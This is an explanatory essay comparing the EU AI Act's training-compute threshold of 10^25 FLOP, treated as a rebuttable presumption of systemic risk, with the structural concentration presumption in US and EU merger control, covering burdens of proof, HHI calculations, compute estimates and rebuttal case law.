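# Compute thresholds as rebuttable presumptions, compared with merger control

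## What is a rebuttable presumption, and what do market concentration and training compute measure?

A rebuttable presumption is a legal rule under which proof of one fact establishes a second fact, unless the affected party brings enough evidence against the second. Merger control, the review of company mergers by competition authorities and courts, has relied on such a presumption since the US Supreme Court's 1963 ruling in *Philadelphia National Bank*. A merger that leaves a market highly concentrated is presumed to harm competition unless the merging firms rebut the presumption. Lawyers call this the structural presumption because it is based on the structure of the market.

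The European Union's AI Act (2024) contains a rule of the same form for general-purpose AI models, which can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. Once a developer has trained such a model with more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP, a computer's elementary arithmetic steps), the law presumes that the model has high-impact capabilities, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models. Its provider must then assess and mitigate systemic risks, which are risks specific to high-impact capabilities that significantly affect the EU market and can spread at scale. The provider may argue that the presumption is wrong for its model. The European Commission enforces these duties, and its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how it intends to apply the rule. The guidelines do not bind providers,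 and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

The comparison between the two rules is an analogy, as no known source shows that the drafters of the AI Act worked from merger law. According to CERRE's *AI Act and Tech Neutrality* (2025), a paper from a Brussels think tank, lawmakers added the compute thresholds partway through the legislative process, when large models such as ChatGPT emerged and did not fit a draft built around AI systems and their contexts of use. The wording of the AI Act's presumption most closely resembles that of the rebuttal test in the Digital Markets Act, the EU's 2022 law on large online platforms. That law is connected to competition policy. The OECD's *Summary of discussion of the Roundtable on the Use of Structural Presumptions* (2026) records that the organisation's secretariat cited it as a recent example of a structural approach.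 The AI Act's presumption may therefore be indirectly related to those in merger control, but nobody has documented this. A more direct link is a proposal for merger control to borrow from the AI Act. In April 2024, a post on Verfassungsblog, a legal blog, suggested presuming that providers of models with systemic risk are large enough to investigate.

### The two burdens

If a sender proves that she posted a letter, the law presumes that it arrived, and an addressee who denies this must produce some evidence. The effect of that evidence depends on whether the presumption has shifted the burden of production or the burden of persuasion. The U.S. Supreme Court distinguished the two in *Schaffer v. Weast* (2005). The burden of production is the duty to come forward with evidence at a given point in the proceeding. The burden of persuasion determines "which party loses if the evidence is closely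 balanced".

That case shows how much the difference can matter. Parents in Maryland challenged a school district's plan for their disabled son. An administrative judge first put the burden of persuasion on the parents and ruled for the district. After a federal court moved the burden to the district, the same judge reconsidered, found the evidence evenly balanced, and ruled for the parents. The Supreme Court put the burden back on the parents because they were the party seeking relief. But it added that the evidence is evenly balanced in very few cases, so the burden of persuasion matters less often than lawyers' interest in it might suggest.

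In US civil cases, the default is Rule 301 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, under which a presumption shifts the burden of production but not the burden of persuasion. Congress rejected the drafting committee's advice to shift the burden of persuasion too. The committee had objected to the "bursting bubble" theory, under which a presumption vanishes as soon as the opponent introduces evidence that could support a contrary finding. Under the conference report, however, the judge may still tell the jury after contrary evidence has come in that it can infer the second fact from the first, for example that a letter arrived because it was posted.

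Merger cases follow the same pattern. In *U.S. v. Baker Hughes, Inc.* (1990), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, explained that high concentration shifts the burden of production to the merging firms. If they rebut the presumption, the government must produce further evidence of harm. The government carries the burden of persuasion throughout.

The AI Act is less clear about which burden its presumption shifts. The European Commission puts on the provider "the burden of adducing evidence" against the presumption, which sounds like a burden of production. But it also asks whether the provider's arguments "manifestly" call the presumption into question, and the Act requires arguments that "demonstrate" the absence of systemic risk. A provider whose evidence only balanced the opposing evidence would probably fail that test. If so, the compute presumption shifts something close to the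 burden of persuasion, and is harder on the affected party than the presumption in American merger law.

### Conclusive presumptions, safe harbours and notification thresholds

Only some numerical thresholds in statutes are rebuttable presumptions. Canada adopted one in June 2024. Its delegates told the OECD roundtable that Canadian law now presumes harm when the merging firms' combined market share exceeds 30%, but lets the firms try to prove otherwise. The AI Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP is also a rebuttable presumption.

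A conclusive presumption admits no contrary evidence, so it is in effect a rule of law. Business at OECD, which represents companies, argued in the OECD's *The Use of Structural Presumptions in Antitrust* (2024) that lawmakers should reserve conclusive presumptions for conduct whose harm is certain or nearly so, and use rebuttable ones where harm is only probable. Companies have an interest in that position, but merger authorities seem to share it in practice. Canada, Germany and the EU all allow rebuttal, and merger control offers no clear example of a conclusive presumption. AI policy has come closer to one. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* describes California's Senate Bill 1047, which the governor vetoed. Under the bill, a covered model fine-tuned with more than 3 × 10^25 operations would have become a separate covered model by definition.

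A safe harbour is a level below which an authority normally raises no objection. The European Commission's note to the OECD roundtable, *The Use of Structural Presumptions in Antitrust* (2024), gives a combined market share of 25% as the level up to which the Commission may presume a merger compatible with EU law. The AI Act has no exact equivalent, but the closest is the Commission's indicative criterion of 10^23 FLOP. A model trained with less compute than that will usually not count as a general-purpose AI model, though the Commission allows for exceptions both above and below the figure. For instance, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP stays outside the category if it can only transcribe speech.

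Finally, a notification threshold requires a firm to report but does not imply harm. Companies in Hungary must notify mergers above certain turnover levels, and the competition authority then decides whether to look closer. In 2023, US Executive Order 14110 similarly required AI developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations; President Trump later revoked it. The AI Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP triggers both a duty to notify and the presumption. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will.

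### Measuring concentration

The usual measure of market concentration is the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), the sum of the squared percentage market shares of all firms in a market:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

A monopolist has a market share of 100 percent, which gives an HHI of 100² = 10,000. Ten firms of equal size give an HHI of 10 × 10² = 1,000. Because the index squares the shares, one large firm raises it more than several small firms with the same combined share.

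A merger between firms with market shares *a* and *b* raises the HHI by 2ab, assuming the merged firm keeps both firms' customers. Before the merger, the two firms contribute a² + b² to the index. Afterwards, the merged firm contributes (a + b)² = a² + 2ab + b², and all other terms stay the same.

Take a market of six firms in which the two smallest merge:

| Firm | Share (%) | Squared share before | Squared share after |
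|---|---|---|---|
| A | 25 | 625 | 625 |
| B | 20 | 400 | 400 |
| C | 20 | 400 | 400 |
| D | 15 | 225 | 225 |
| E | 10 | 100 | 400 (E and F together) |
| F | 10 | 100 | |
| **HHI** | | **1,850** | **2,050** |

The rise is 2 × 10 × 10 = 200. If the two largest firms had merged instead, it would have been 2 × 25 × 20 = 1,000.

Different authorities would treat this small merger differently. Canada also presumes harm when a merger adds more than 100 points and takes the HHI above 1,800, so the example falls under its presumption. In the EU, the merged firm's 20% share is below the 25% level for presumed compatibility. But the HHI is just outside the range in which the European Commission says it is unlikely to find a problem (below 1,000, or between 1,000 and 2,000 with a rise of less than 250). Under the EU guidelines, these HHI levels create no presumption either way. The levels date from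 2004 and may soon change. Law360's *'Resilience,' Scale Up For Changes In EU Merger Overhaul* reported that the EU was due to finalise its merger reforms by the end of 2026.

The market shares used in this calculation depend on where the analyst draws the boundary of the market. If the six firms also compete with others in a market twice as large, each of their shares halves, and the same merger adds 2 × 5 × 5 = 50 points instead of 200.

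### Measuring training compute

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model. Chip speed, by contrast, is measured in operations per second. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, give the example of the NVIDIA A100, a chip common in AI training, which can perform 312 trillion operations per second. At that speed, one chip completes about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week. Reaching 10^25 operations in a week would take about 53,000 of these chips, and more in practice, because chips rarely run at full speed.

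For most large language models a short formula gives a good estimate:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here C is training compute in FLOP, P is the number of parameters (the model's adjustable numbers) and D is the number of training tokens (the word fragments in the training text). The factor of 6 comes from the two passes for each token. The forward pass, which produces a prediction, takes about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. The backward pass, which calculates how to adjust the parameters, takes about four.

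In one of the European Commission's examples, a model with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens takes 6 × 3.8 × 10^9 × 3.3 × 10^12, or about 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. In another, a model with 600 million parameters trained on 36 trillion tokens takes 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP. The smaller model takes more compute, which is why the Commission prefers this single number to separate limits on model size and data. By the same formula, a model with 100 billion parameters would cross 10^25 FLOP at roughly 17 trillion tokens. Providers can also calculate compute from their hardware, multiplying the number of chips by running time, peak speed and average utilisation. The Commission accepts either method if the provider believes the result is accurate to within 30%.

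Measuring training compute also requires deciding what to count. The AI Act counts the compute for all activities meant to enhance a model before deployment, including fine-tuning (further training on narrower data) and generating synthetic training data. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, the first large training run, partly because re-measuring every fine-tuned version would be burdensome. When they wrote, fine-tuning usually added about 1% to the total. The choice matters more for models whose developers use a lot of compute after pre-training.

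### Why regulators use these numbers

A merger authority wants to assess market power, the ability of a firm to raise prices or lower quality without losing too many customers. It cannot observe the effect of a merger that has not happened, but it can usually estimate market shares. In theory, market shares are linked to market power because customers can no longer switch between rivals that have merged, which matters more when fewer other rivals remain. The European Commission adds that large increases in share through mergers between competitors correlate strongly with later price rises. The *level* of concentration is less closely linked to market power. The Commission's delegates described this link to the OECD as moderate, because a market with few firms can still be competitive if newcomers can enter easily, and a firm with a small share can have considerable power if its product is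 distinctive.

Compute stands in for capability because of scaling laws, the observed pattern that a model's prediction error falls predictably as training compute grows. Lower error tends to bring greater capability. A developer can also estimate compute before training starts, when there is no model yet to test. But capability does not always rise smoothly with compute. According to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, early versions of GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI, scored close to zero on a test of arithmetic, and performance then jumped at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Better algorithms also reduce the compute that a given capability requires. Heim and Koessler favour compute thresholds but call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk, since compute only correlates with prediction error, error with capability, and capability with risk. They would therefore use it as a first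 filter and let closer evaluation determine which safeguards a model needs. The AI Act's presumption concerns capability, so at least at the classification stage it does not rely on the link between capability and risk, which is the loosest of the three.

### False positives and false negatives

A presumption produces a false positive when it catches a harmless merger or a model without high-impact capabilities, and a false negative when it misses a harmful merger or a model with such capabilities. Raising the threshold reduces false positives but increases false negatives, and lowering it does the reverse.

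If the European Commission judged the following cases correctly, market share can overstate or understate a merger's risk to competition. The Commission treats shares above 50% as evidence of a dominant position. Yet it cleared the merger of the appliance makers Arçelik and Whirlpool without conditions, even though their combined share exceeded 50% in various markets, because customers had other suppliers. In the merger of the chemical companies Dow and DuPont, it raised concerns about markets where the combined share was below 25%.

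Rebuttal can correct only false positives. A firm that the presumption misses has no reason to contest it, so the authority needs another way to cover such cases. Merger authorities can investigate below their concentration thresholds, and the European Commission can designate a model as posing systemic risk even if it was trained with less than 10^25 FLOP.

In the AI case, whether the presumption is wrong about a model also depends on when the provider releases it. The Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, and the Commission does not treat them as a fixed level. A model that the presumption catches correctly at its release would therefore be a false positive if its provider released the same model two years later, after the most advanced models had improved.

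## How does the merger presumption work, and what evidence rebuts it?

The merger presumption comes from a lawsuit over two banks. In November 1960 the boards of the Philadelphia National Bank and the Girard Trust Corn Exchange Bank agreed to merge. They were the second and third largest of the 42 commercial banks based in the Philadelphia area, and the merged bank would have been the largest, with about 36% of deposits and 34% of net loans. The Attorney General and two federal banking agencies warned that competition would suffer. The Comptroller of the Currency had the power to approve the merger and did so, because he thought customers would still have enough alternatives. The government sued the next day. It lost at trial, but in 1963 the U.S. Supreme Court reversed and ordered the lower court to block the merger.

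### Why the Supreme Court wanted a shortcut

The government had sued under Section 7 of the Clayton Act, which forbids mergers whose effect "may be substantially to lessen competition". To apply that test, a judge has to predict how a market will develop, and the Supreme Court thought the economic data for such predictions were "both complex and elusive". It also worried that companies could not plan if they could not tell whether a merger was legal. Congress had tightened Section 7 in 1950 because it feared rising concentration, and the Court took this as a reason to let the government skip detailed proof of harm in some cases. If a merger gives one firm an undue share of the market and significantly increases concentration, a court must block it unless there is "evidence clearly showing" that it is unlikely to harm competition.

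The Court then estimated that the merged bank would have "at least 30%" of the market. It marked the share down to this figure because the available data left out some competitors, such as banks that did business in the area without an office there. It held that 30% was clearly too much and declined to name a minimum. The scholars it cited had mostly proposed thresholds of 20% or 25%. The 30% threshold in today's US merger guidelines therefore began as a cautious estimate of one bank's share. The merger would also have raised the combined share of the area's two largest banks from 44% to 59%.

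These percentages depended on how the geographic market was defined. The trial judge thought the banks competed across much of the north-eastern United States, which would have made their shares far smaller. The Supreme Court accepted that large borrowers could look for loans in New York, while the smallest might depend on the nearest branch. It settled on Philadelphia and the three neighbouring counties as a "workable compromise" between the wider and narrower areas.

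*Reading Guidance* (Collins 2026), written for a merger law course at Georgetown University, traces the presumption to the economic theory that prevailed in 1963, which held that a market's structure determines how firms behave and therefore how competitive the market is. In *Philadelphia National Bank: Bad Economics, Bad Law, Good Riddance*, Ginsburg and Wright object that the Court turned the prevailing theory into law. Their objection weakens one of the Court's two reasons for the presumption. The other reason, that judges cannot conduct a full economic inquiry in every case, would still hold if the theory changed, provided that the presumption is right often enough.

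The banks were allowed to rebut the presumption, but the Court rejected everything they offered. Bank officers testified that competition would remain vigorous, but the Court gave this little weight because they offered no concrete reasons. Other witnesses pointed to the 40 banks that would remain. The Court replied that unhappy customers have alternatives in every market short of a monopoly, and that only one new bank had opened in the area in ten years. The banks also argued that a larger bank could compete with New York banks for very large loans. The Court refused to weigh gains in one market against harm in another, because every firm in an industry could then justify mergers until it was as large as the leader.

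### The three steps of *Baker Hughes*

Over the next few years rebuttal almost disappeared. In 1966 the Supreme Court ruled against a merger that gave a grocery chain 7.5% of the Los Angeles market, and another that gave a brewer 4.49% of national beer sales. The Court changed course in 1974, and lower courts began to take the merging firms' evidence seriously. US courts today use the procedure from *Baker Hughes*, a 1990 D.C. Circuit ruling. In that case, Tamrock, a Finnish-owned maker of hydraulic rigs for drilling hard rock underground, wanted to buy its competitor Secoma from the American company Baker Hughes.

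At the first step, the government has to show high concentration. Between 1986 and 1988, Tamrock averaged 40.8% of US sales and Secoma 17.5%. A merger between them adds twice the product of their shares (2ab) to the HHI, or about 1,428 points. The government calculated a rise from 2,878 to 4,303, easily enough to raise the presumption.

At the second step, the firms have to produce evidence that the concentration figures give an inaccurate picture of the merger's probable effect. They can explain why their merger is unlikely to reduce competition or discredit the data behind the presumption, and Tamrock and Secoma did both.

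If they succeed, the case returns to the government for the third step. Here the government brought no further evidence of harm and lost.

On appeal, the government argued that the trial judge should have required the firms, at the second step, to show clearly that new competitors would enter the market quickly and effectively. The D.C. Circuit rejected that standard. Firms that must clearly disprove harm have to win the central dispute in the case, so their burden of production would in effect become the burden of persuasion. The court found this especially hard to justify because the government can establish the presumption with market statistics alone. The word "clearly" comes from *Philadelphia National Bank*, but the D.C. Circuit observed that the Supreme Court had dropped it in later cases. The European Commission's "manifestly" test for AI models resembles the standard the D.C. Circuit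 rejected.

The court did say that the more compelling the government's initial case, the more evidence the firms need to rebut it. Collins adds that the presumption grows stronger as fewer competitors remain, and is especially strong when a merger leaves only two.

This sliding scale is not a formula, as the figures in *Baker Hughes* show when set beside those of four mergers that US authorities successfully challenged:

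| Case | HHI after merger | Rise in HHI | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evanston Northwestern Healthcare (2007) | 2,739 | 384 | Unlawful |
| H&R Block (2011) | 4,691 | 400 | Blocked |
| Heinz (2001) | 5,285 | 510 | Blocked |
| Anthem (2017) | 3,000 | 537 | Blocked |
| Baker Hughes (1990) | 4,303 | 1,425 | Allowed |

Collins picked the four successful challenges because their increases were unusually small, so the table doesn't show a typical firm's chances. But Tamrock and Secoma won with an increase more than twice as large as any of the others. They could do so because the high figures against them came from poor data.

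### Market shares that mispredict competition

A merger case is about future competition, which past market shares may not predict. Firms that make this argument have to identify something specific about their market that makes past shares a bad guide. The leading example is the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. General Dynamics Corp.* (1974), which concerned the purchase of a coal company, United Electric. The government relied mainly on past production statistics, which showed that the merged firm had about 23% of sales and that the two largest firms in the market had about half.

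But United Electric had little coal left in the ground and had already committed nearly all of it to customers under long-term contracts, so it had almost none with which to compete for new business. Losing it as an independent seller could do little harm, and the Court allowed the merger. The statistics were accurate, but uncommitted reserves would have been a better measure of future competition.

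In *Baker Hughes* the problem was that the market was small. Customers in the United States bought 22 of the drilling rigs in 1986, 43 in 1987 and 38 in 1988, so a single sale could add between two and five percentage points to a seller's share. Tamrock and Secoma had a combined share of 76% in 1988, but their average over the three years was about 58%. Secoma sold no rigs in the country in 1983 or 1984 but led the market by 1989.

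The same kind of argument failed in the D.C. Circuit's *Federal Trade Commission v. H.J. Heinz Co. and Milnot Holding Corporation* (2001). Heinz wanted to buy Beech-Nut, which would have cut the number of large American baby-food makers from three to two. The firms argued that they hardly competed, because each was strong in different parts of the country. In the areas that accounted for 80% of Beech-Nut's sales, Heinz had a share of only about 2%. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which shares US merger enforcement with the Justice Department, replied that the firms also competed to get into supermarkets. Nearly all supermarkets stocked the market leader, Gerber, and most had room for at most one other brand. Heinz and Beech-Nut competed intensely to be that brand, including by paying shops for shelf space. A merger would have ended that competition, even in towns where shoppers never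 saw the two brands side by side.

### Entry and expansion by competitors

A merged firm cannot keep its prices high for long if new competitors would arrive or existing ones would grow. Firms that make this argument must show that barriers to entry are low enough for that to happen. In 1984 a federal appeals court accepted the argument for rubbish collection in Dallas and Fort Worth, where a newcomer could start with little more than a truck and some containers.

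The evidence in *Baker Hughes* was more mixed. Two companies had entered the US market for drilling rigs in 1989, and several manufacturers active in Canada and elsewhere could follow if prices rose. A US sales and service network was cheap to build. But buyers tended to return to suppliers they knew, large manufacturers had lower costs, and some foreign firms had already tried to enter and failed. The trial judge still thought entry likely, and the D.C. Circuit agreed.

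It also explained why it would not require proof of quick and effective entry. To provide that proof, merging firms would need to know their potential competitors' plans, and those competitors have good reason to play down any intention to enter. The threat of entry can also restrain prices even if nobody enters.

Firms now face a stricter test than this reasoning suggests. Since 1992 the US agencies' guidelines have called for assessing whether entry would be timely, likely and sufficient to counteract the harm, and courts have widely adopted that wording. This test is close to the "quick and effective" standard that the D.C. Circuit rejected. In January 2024 a federal judge in Boston blocked JetBlue's purchase of Spirit, a low-fare airline, partly because he doubted that other airlines would replace Spirit's flights soon enough.

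### Powerful buyers

Large and well-informed customers may be able to protect themselves from a merged firm. The drilling rigs in *Baker Hughes* cost hundreds of thousands of dollars each, and a single order could exceed $1 million. Buyers studied their options and usually insisted on several confidential bids. The trial judge found that this would encourage competition even among very few sellers. The D.C. Circuit gave the finding considerable weight but did not decide whether powerful buyers would have been enough to rebut the presumption without the evidence on entry.

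They may not, because a buyer's size gives it little leverage if it has no other supplier to turn to. Sanford Health, a hospital group in North Dakota, tried to buy a large physicians' practice in the Bismarck area. According to the FTC's complaint, the merged group would have had 100% of the market for general surgery physician services and very high shares of three other markets. Sanford argued that the state's dominant health insurer could resist higher prices. In 2019 a federal appeals court upheld an injunction against the merger. The insurer could hardly sell policies in Bismarck without Sanford's doctors in its network, so it was in a poor position to refuse their terms.

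### Efficiencies

Merging firms often claim that the merger will save them money and make them compete harder. *Philadelphia National Bank* seemed to rule out this argument, since the Supreme Court held that wider economic benefits cannot justify a merger that substantially reduces competition. But agencies and lower courts came to consider such efficiencies when they affect competition in the same market. The firms must show that the savings are verifiable, could not be achieved without the merger, and will benefit customers enough to outweigh the harm.

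Heinz had a plausible case for the merger. Its factory in Pittsburgh, which it had modernised in 1991 for $120 million, was running at 40% of capacity, while Beech-Nut made all its baby food in a factory built in 1907. The companies planned to combine Heinz's cheap production with Beech-Nut's better recipes and take on Gerber, which had 65% of the market. The trial judge found it "more probable than not" that the merger would increase competition.

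The appeals court reversed his decision. The Middle Market's *Baby Food Deal Is Dropped* reported that the court did not accept that the efficiencies outweighed the loss of one of the three main competitors. Heinz had 17.4% of the market and Beech-Nut had 15.4%, and the merger would have raised the HHI by 510 points to 5,285. The court held that concentration this high required extraordinary efficiencies. It also doubted that Heinz needed the merger, because Heinz was offering $185 million for Beech-Nut and nobody had asked whether it could develop better recipes itself for less. The court observed, in a passage on the FTC's website, that "no court has ever approved a merger to duopoly under similar circumstances".

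The ruling came at an early stage, which limits what we can learn from it about efficiencies. The FTC was seeking a preliminary injunction to hold up the merger until its own administrative judges could decide whether the deal was legal. To grant one, the D.C. Circuit required only questions serious enough to deserve full investigation. In practice, companies usually abandon a merger after such an injunction. The appeals judges had doubted that this would happen here, but District Judge Robertson later recorded that Heinz announced within hours that it was giving up. Nobody tested the claimed savings in a full trial on the merger's legality.

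### A failing firm

A company buying a competitor that is about to collapse may argue that the merger does no harm, because the competitor would soon have stopped competing anyway. US courts accept this argument only if the failing company faces imminent failure, has little prospect of recovering through reorganisation, and has looked without success for another buyer whose ownership would do less damage to competition.

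The U.S. Supreme Court accepted the failing-company defence in 1930 for a shoe manufacturer that was close to insolvency and had no other prospective purchaser. It rejected the defence in 1969 for two newspapers in Tucson, Arizona, that had combined their business operations. The weaker paper had been losing money, but its owners were not about to close it and had not tried to sell it to anyone else. In *Philadelphia National Bank* the defence was unavailable because both banks were healthy, but the Court suggested that it might be somewhat broader for banks, since a bank failure does more damage to the public than most business failures.

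Firms can also argue that their market shares overstate their strength because they are financially weak, even if they are not failing. An appeals court accepted this argument in a 1977 case about the farm-equipment maker International Harvester, but it also relied on strong competition in the market and on the acquired company's independence. Weakness alone is less convincing because a weak company may recover, or a new owner may revive it, while a merger permanently removes it as a competitor.

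### A divestiture offered as a cure

Merging firms sometimes promise to sell part of their business to another company so that the merger no longer removes a competitor. They have to show that the sale will happen and that the buyer will be able to compete. Courts look at the buyer's experience, its independence from the seller, what it is buying and how much it is paying. A suspiciously low price may mean that the buyer could profit even if it failed as a competitor.

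This defence failed in *Kroger* (2024). Kroger and Albertsons, two of the largest American supermarket chains, offered to sell 579 shops to C&S, a grocery wholesaler that ran few supermarkets of its own. A federal judge in Oregon doubted that C&S could turn them into a serious competitor. C&S would have had to rely on Kroger and Albertsons for services during a long transition, and it had a record of reselling supermarkets it had bought. The judge blocked the merger, and Albertsons withdrew.

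The defence succeeded a year later. The private equity firm GTCR already controlled Biocoat, which makes slippery coatings for catheters and other medical devices, when it agreed to buy Biocoat's competitor Surmodics. After the FTC sued, the companies agreed to sell part of Biocoat's business to Integer, a device manufacturer. In November 2025 a federal judge in Chicago considered this sale as part of the companies' rebuttal and refused to block the merger.

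The agencies have argued that a divestiture should fully replace the competition that the merger removes. In a 2023 ruling on Illumina, a maker of gene-sequencing machines, a federal appeals court required less at the rebuttal stage. The firm only had to show that its proposed remedy reduced the harm enough that competition would probably not suffer *substantially*. This standard follows from the wording of Section 7, and it makes divestiture one of the more promising kinds of rebuttal. Firms can redesign the deal after seeing the government's objections, but they can do little about the number of potential entrants or the size of their customers.

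### Rebuttal since the 2023 guidelines

The US agencies lowered their thresholds in December 2023. They now presume harm when a merger raises the HHI by more than 100 points and either takes it above 1,800 or gives the merged firm more than 30% of the market. These figures don't bind courts. Collins, writing in August 2026, finds that judges treat them as persuasive economic evidence but rely more on earlier decisions about markets with similar concentration. Judges also increasingly cite the 30% figure directly from *Philadelphia National Bank*.

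The new thresholds have had little effect on which cases reach court, because the agencies hardly ever litigate over mergers close to them. Most recent decisions therefore concern mergers that would also have failed the older, more lenient test. We can learn from them how rebuttal works against a strong initial case, but very little about how it would work for a merger that adds 110 points in a moderately concentrated market.

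In *FTC v. Tapestry* (2024), the FTC challenged a plan by Tapestry, which owns the handbag brands Coach and Kate Spade, to buy Capri, the owner of Michael Kors. A federal judge accepted the FTC's claim that "accessible luxury" handbags form their own market, between cheap bags and those of the most expensive fashion houses. In that market the three brands were close competitors with a large combined share. The companies argued that new brands enter the handbag business all the time and that Michael Kors was in decline. The judge found that neither point overcame the presumption, and the companies abandoned the deal.

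The government can also lose before rebuttal begins. If it fails to prove the market it alleges, it has no reliable market shares, so the presumption never arises. The Philadelphia banks won at trial partly for this reason, before the Supreme Court redefined the market. In 2004 a federal judge in California found that a 35% share did not trigger the presumption against the software company Oracle, because the competing products differed too much for market shares to show which firms competed closely with each other.

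The FTC lost *Tempur Sealy* (2025), but its argument did not rely on a presumption based on two competitors' combined shares, so the case isn't evidence of how easily firms can rebut one. Tempur Sealy, a mattress manufacturer, was buying Mattress Firm, the largest American chain of mattress shops. A merger between a supplier and a retailer leaves the number of competing manufacturers unchanged. The FTC's concern was that Mattress Firm would stop selling other manufacturers' products. A federal judge in Texas refused to stop the purchase, in part because he did not accept the FTC's claim that premium mattresses were a separate market.

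Of these decisions, only *GTCR/Surmodics* is a clear example of firms overcoming a case based on concentration, and they did it by changing the deal. Success rates in court are a poor measure of how often rebuttal works, because the agency may drop its investigation if the firms' evidence is convincing, and firms without such evidence may abandon the merger before trial.

### The European approach

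The European Commission investigates and decides on EU mergers, and companies can challenge its decisions in court. It uses market shares and the HHI to help decide which mergers to examine closely. A merger of competitors normally qualifies for a simplified procedure if their combined market share is below 20%, or if it is below 50% and the HHI rises by less than 150. The Commission likens these thresholds to presumptions, but they mainly determine how thorough its review will be. It can still fully review a merger that qualifies for the simplified procedure, for instance when both companies are important innovators.

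In a full review, the Commission also considers how closely the firms compete, whether their competitors have spare capacity and how easily customers can switch. It therefore considers from the start most of the evidence that American firms would use for rebuttal. Market shares still affect how much proof each side needs. The Commission has to present particularly convincing evidence of harm if it objects to a merger despite low shares, and so do companies that deny having market power despite high shares.

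The EU's Court of Justice settled the Commission's burden of proof in *CK Telecoms* (2023). The Commission had blocked a merger between Three and O2 in 2016 because it would have reduced the number of mobile network operators in the United Kingdom from four to three. A lower EU court annulled the decision, holding that the Commission had to show a "strong probability" of significant harm to competition. The Court of Justice set that judgment aside, ruling that the Commission has to show only that harm is more likely than not, and that EU law contains no general presumption that a merger is lawful or unlawful. It also rejected the lower court's view that the Commission must take into account some standard efficiencies that every merger brings. Companies have to demonstrate any efficiencies they want credit for.

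The burden of persuasion therefore rests on the authority in both systems, but the systems differ in what happens if the companies offer no rebuttal. An American court that finds high concentration must then rule for the government. In the EU, an HHI figure alone would not be enough to block the merger, although a combined share above 50% comes closer.

Germany's system falls between the two. Its competition statute contains rebuttable presumptions of market dominance, but the competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, must still investigate all the relevant facts itself. Germany's contribution to the OECD roundtable describes the presumptions as mostly a supporting consideration in the authority's decisions. Their main benefit is that they give companies a strong incentive to hand over early the information needed for a complete assessment.

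## How does the EU AI Act presume systemic risk from training compute?

The AI Act's compute presumption takes effect without a lawsuit or an official decision. Providers apply it to themselves by adding up the operations used to train a model and comparing the total with 10^25 FLOP. The presumption in American merger law, by contrast, has no effect until a government agency goes to court and proves high concentration.

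### From compute to legal duties

Under *Article 51* of the EU AI Act, a model that crosses the compute threshold is presumed only to have high-impact capabilities. A separate rule classifies any general-purpose AI model with such capabilities as a model with systemic risk. *Recital 111*, in the preamble, merges the two steps, so a model that crosses the threshold is presumed to have systemic risk. The difference matters only to a provider that contests the classification, because it affects what the provider has to disprove.

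The Act classifies a model with high-impact capabilities as having systemic risk, regardless of how the model acquired them. On the wording of Articles 51 and 52, a model trained with 5 × 10^24 FLOP that matched the best models would qualify, and its provider would have to report it. But the European Commission ties this duty to events that raise the presumption of systemic risk. Currently, this happens when a model passes 10^25 FLOP, or when another company modifies a model with high-impact capabilities using enough compute to pass a separate threshold. A provider whose model is below 10^25 FLOP therefore has no clear trigger for reporting it.

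The classification brings four extra duties, set out in artificialintelligenceact.eu's copy of *Article 55*. Providers must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave. They must assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level from developing, releasing or using the model. They must report serious incidents without undue delay to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. They must also protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattacks.

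These duties come on top of those for all general-purpose models, such as keeping technical documentation and having a copyright policy. Developers of open-source models are normally exempt from some of the documentation duties, but not if their model has systemic risk.

Article 55 also contains a presumption in the provider's favour. If a provider complies with a harmonised European standard, the law presumes that it meets the duties the standard covers. Until such a standard exists, providers can rely on a code of practice. Those that use neither have to show the Commission that their own methods are adequate.

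### A fixed number and a moving standard

The Act sets a numerical threshold for compute but not for capability. Because high-impact capabilities are defined relative to the most advanced models, what counts as high-impact changes as AI improves, while the compute threshold that triggers the presumption of such capabilities stays the same until the Commission uses its power to amend it. A European Commission question-and-answer page likewise ties systemic risk to the most advanced models "at any given point in time".

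Better training methods partly offset this shift, because a new model gets more capability out of 10^25 operations than an old one did. But the leading developers benefit from better methods too, and if they also use more compute, their models pull further ahead of those at the threshold. The presumption then becomes less accurate each year if the threshold stays the same.

The merger presumption doesn't have this problem in the same form. A market with an HHI of 2,000 does not become more competitive because other markets become more concentrated. Economists may change their minds about how much harm an HHI of 2,000 implies, but the harm is not defined by how a merger ranks against others.

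### Two models on either side of the line

The formula C ≈ 6 × P × D shows roughly where a language model falls. For a model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, it gives:

C ≈ 6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP

This is 63% of the threshold, so the presumption does not apply. For a model with 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens, the result is:

C ≈ 6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

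This is almost four times the threshold. The numbers are close to those Meta published for two Llama 3 models in 2024. Both models had about the same amount of training text, so nearly all the difference in compute comes from their size.

The European Commission tolerates a 30% error in compute estimates, partly because providers may have to make them before training is complete. An error of that size would not move either of these models across the threshold. The smaller one would total 8.2 × 10^24 FLOP if it had used 30% more compute than estimated, and the larger one would total about 2.7 × 10^25 if it had used 30% less.

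The tolerance matters for estimates between about 7.7 × 10^24 and 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP. A provider that reports 9 × 10^24 in good faith may have used 1.17 × 10^25, which is over the threshold. The Commission bases the duty to notify on the estimate, but it expects providers to document their assumptions and keep monitoring their compute if the estimate is below the threshold.

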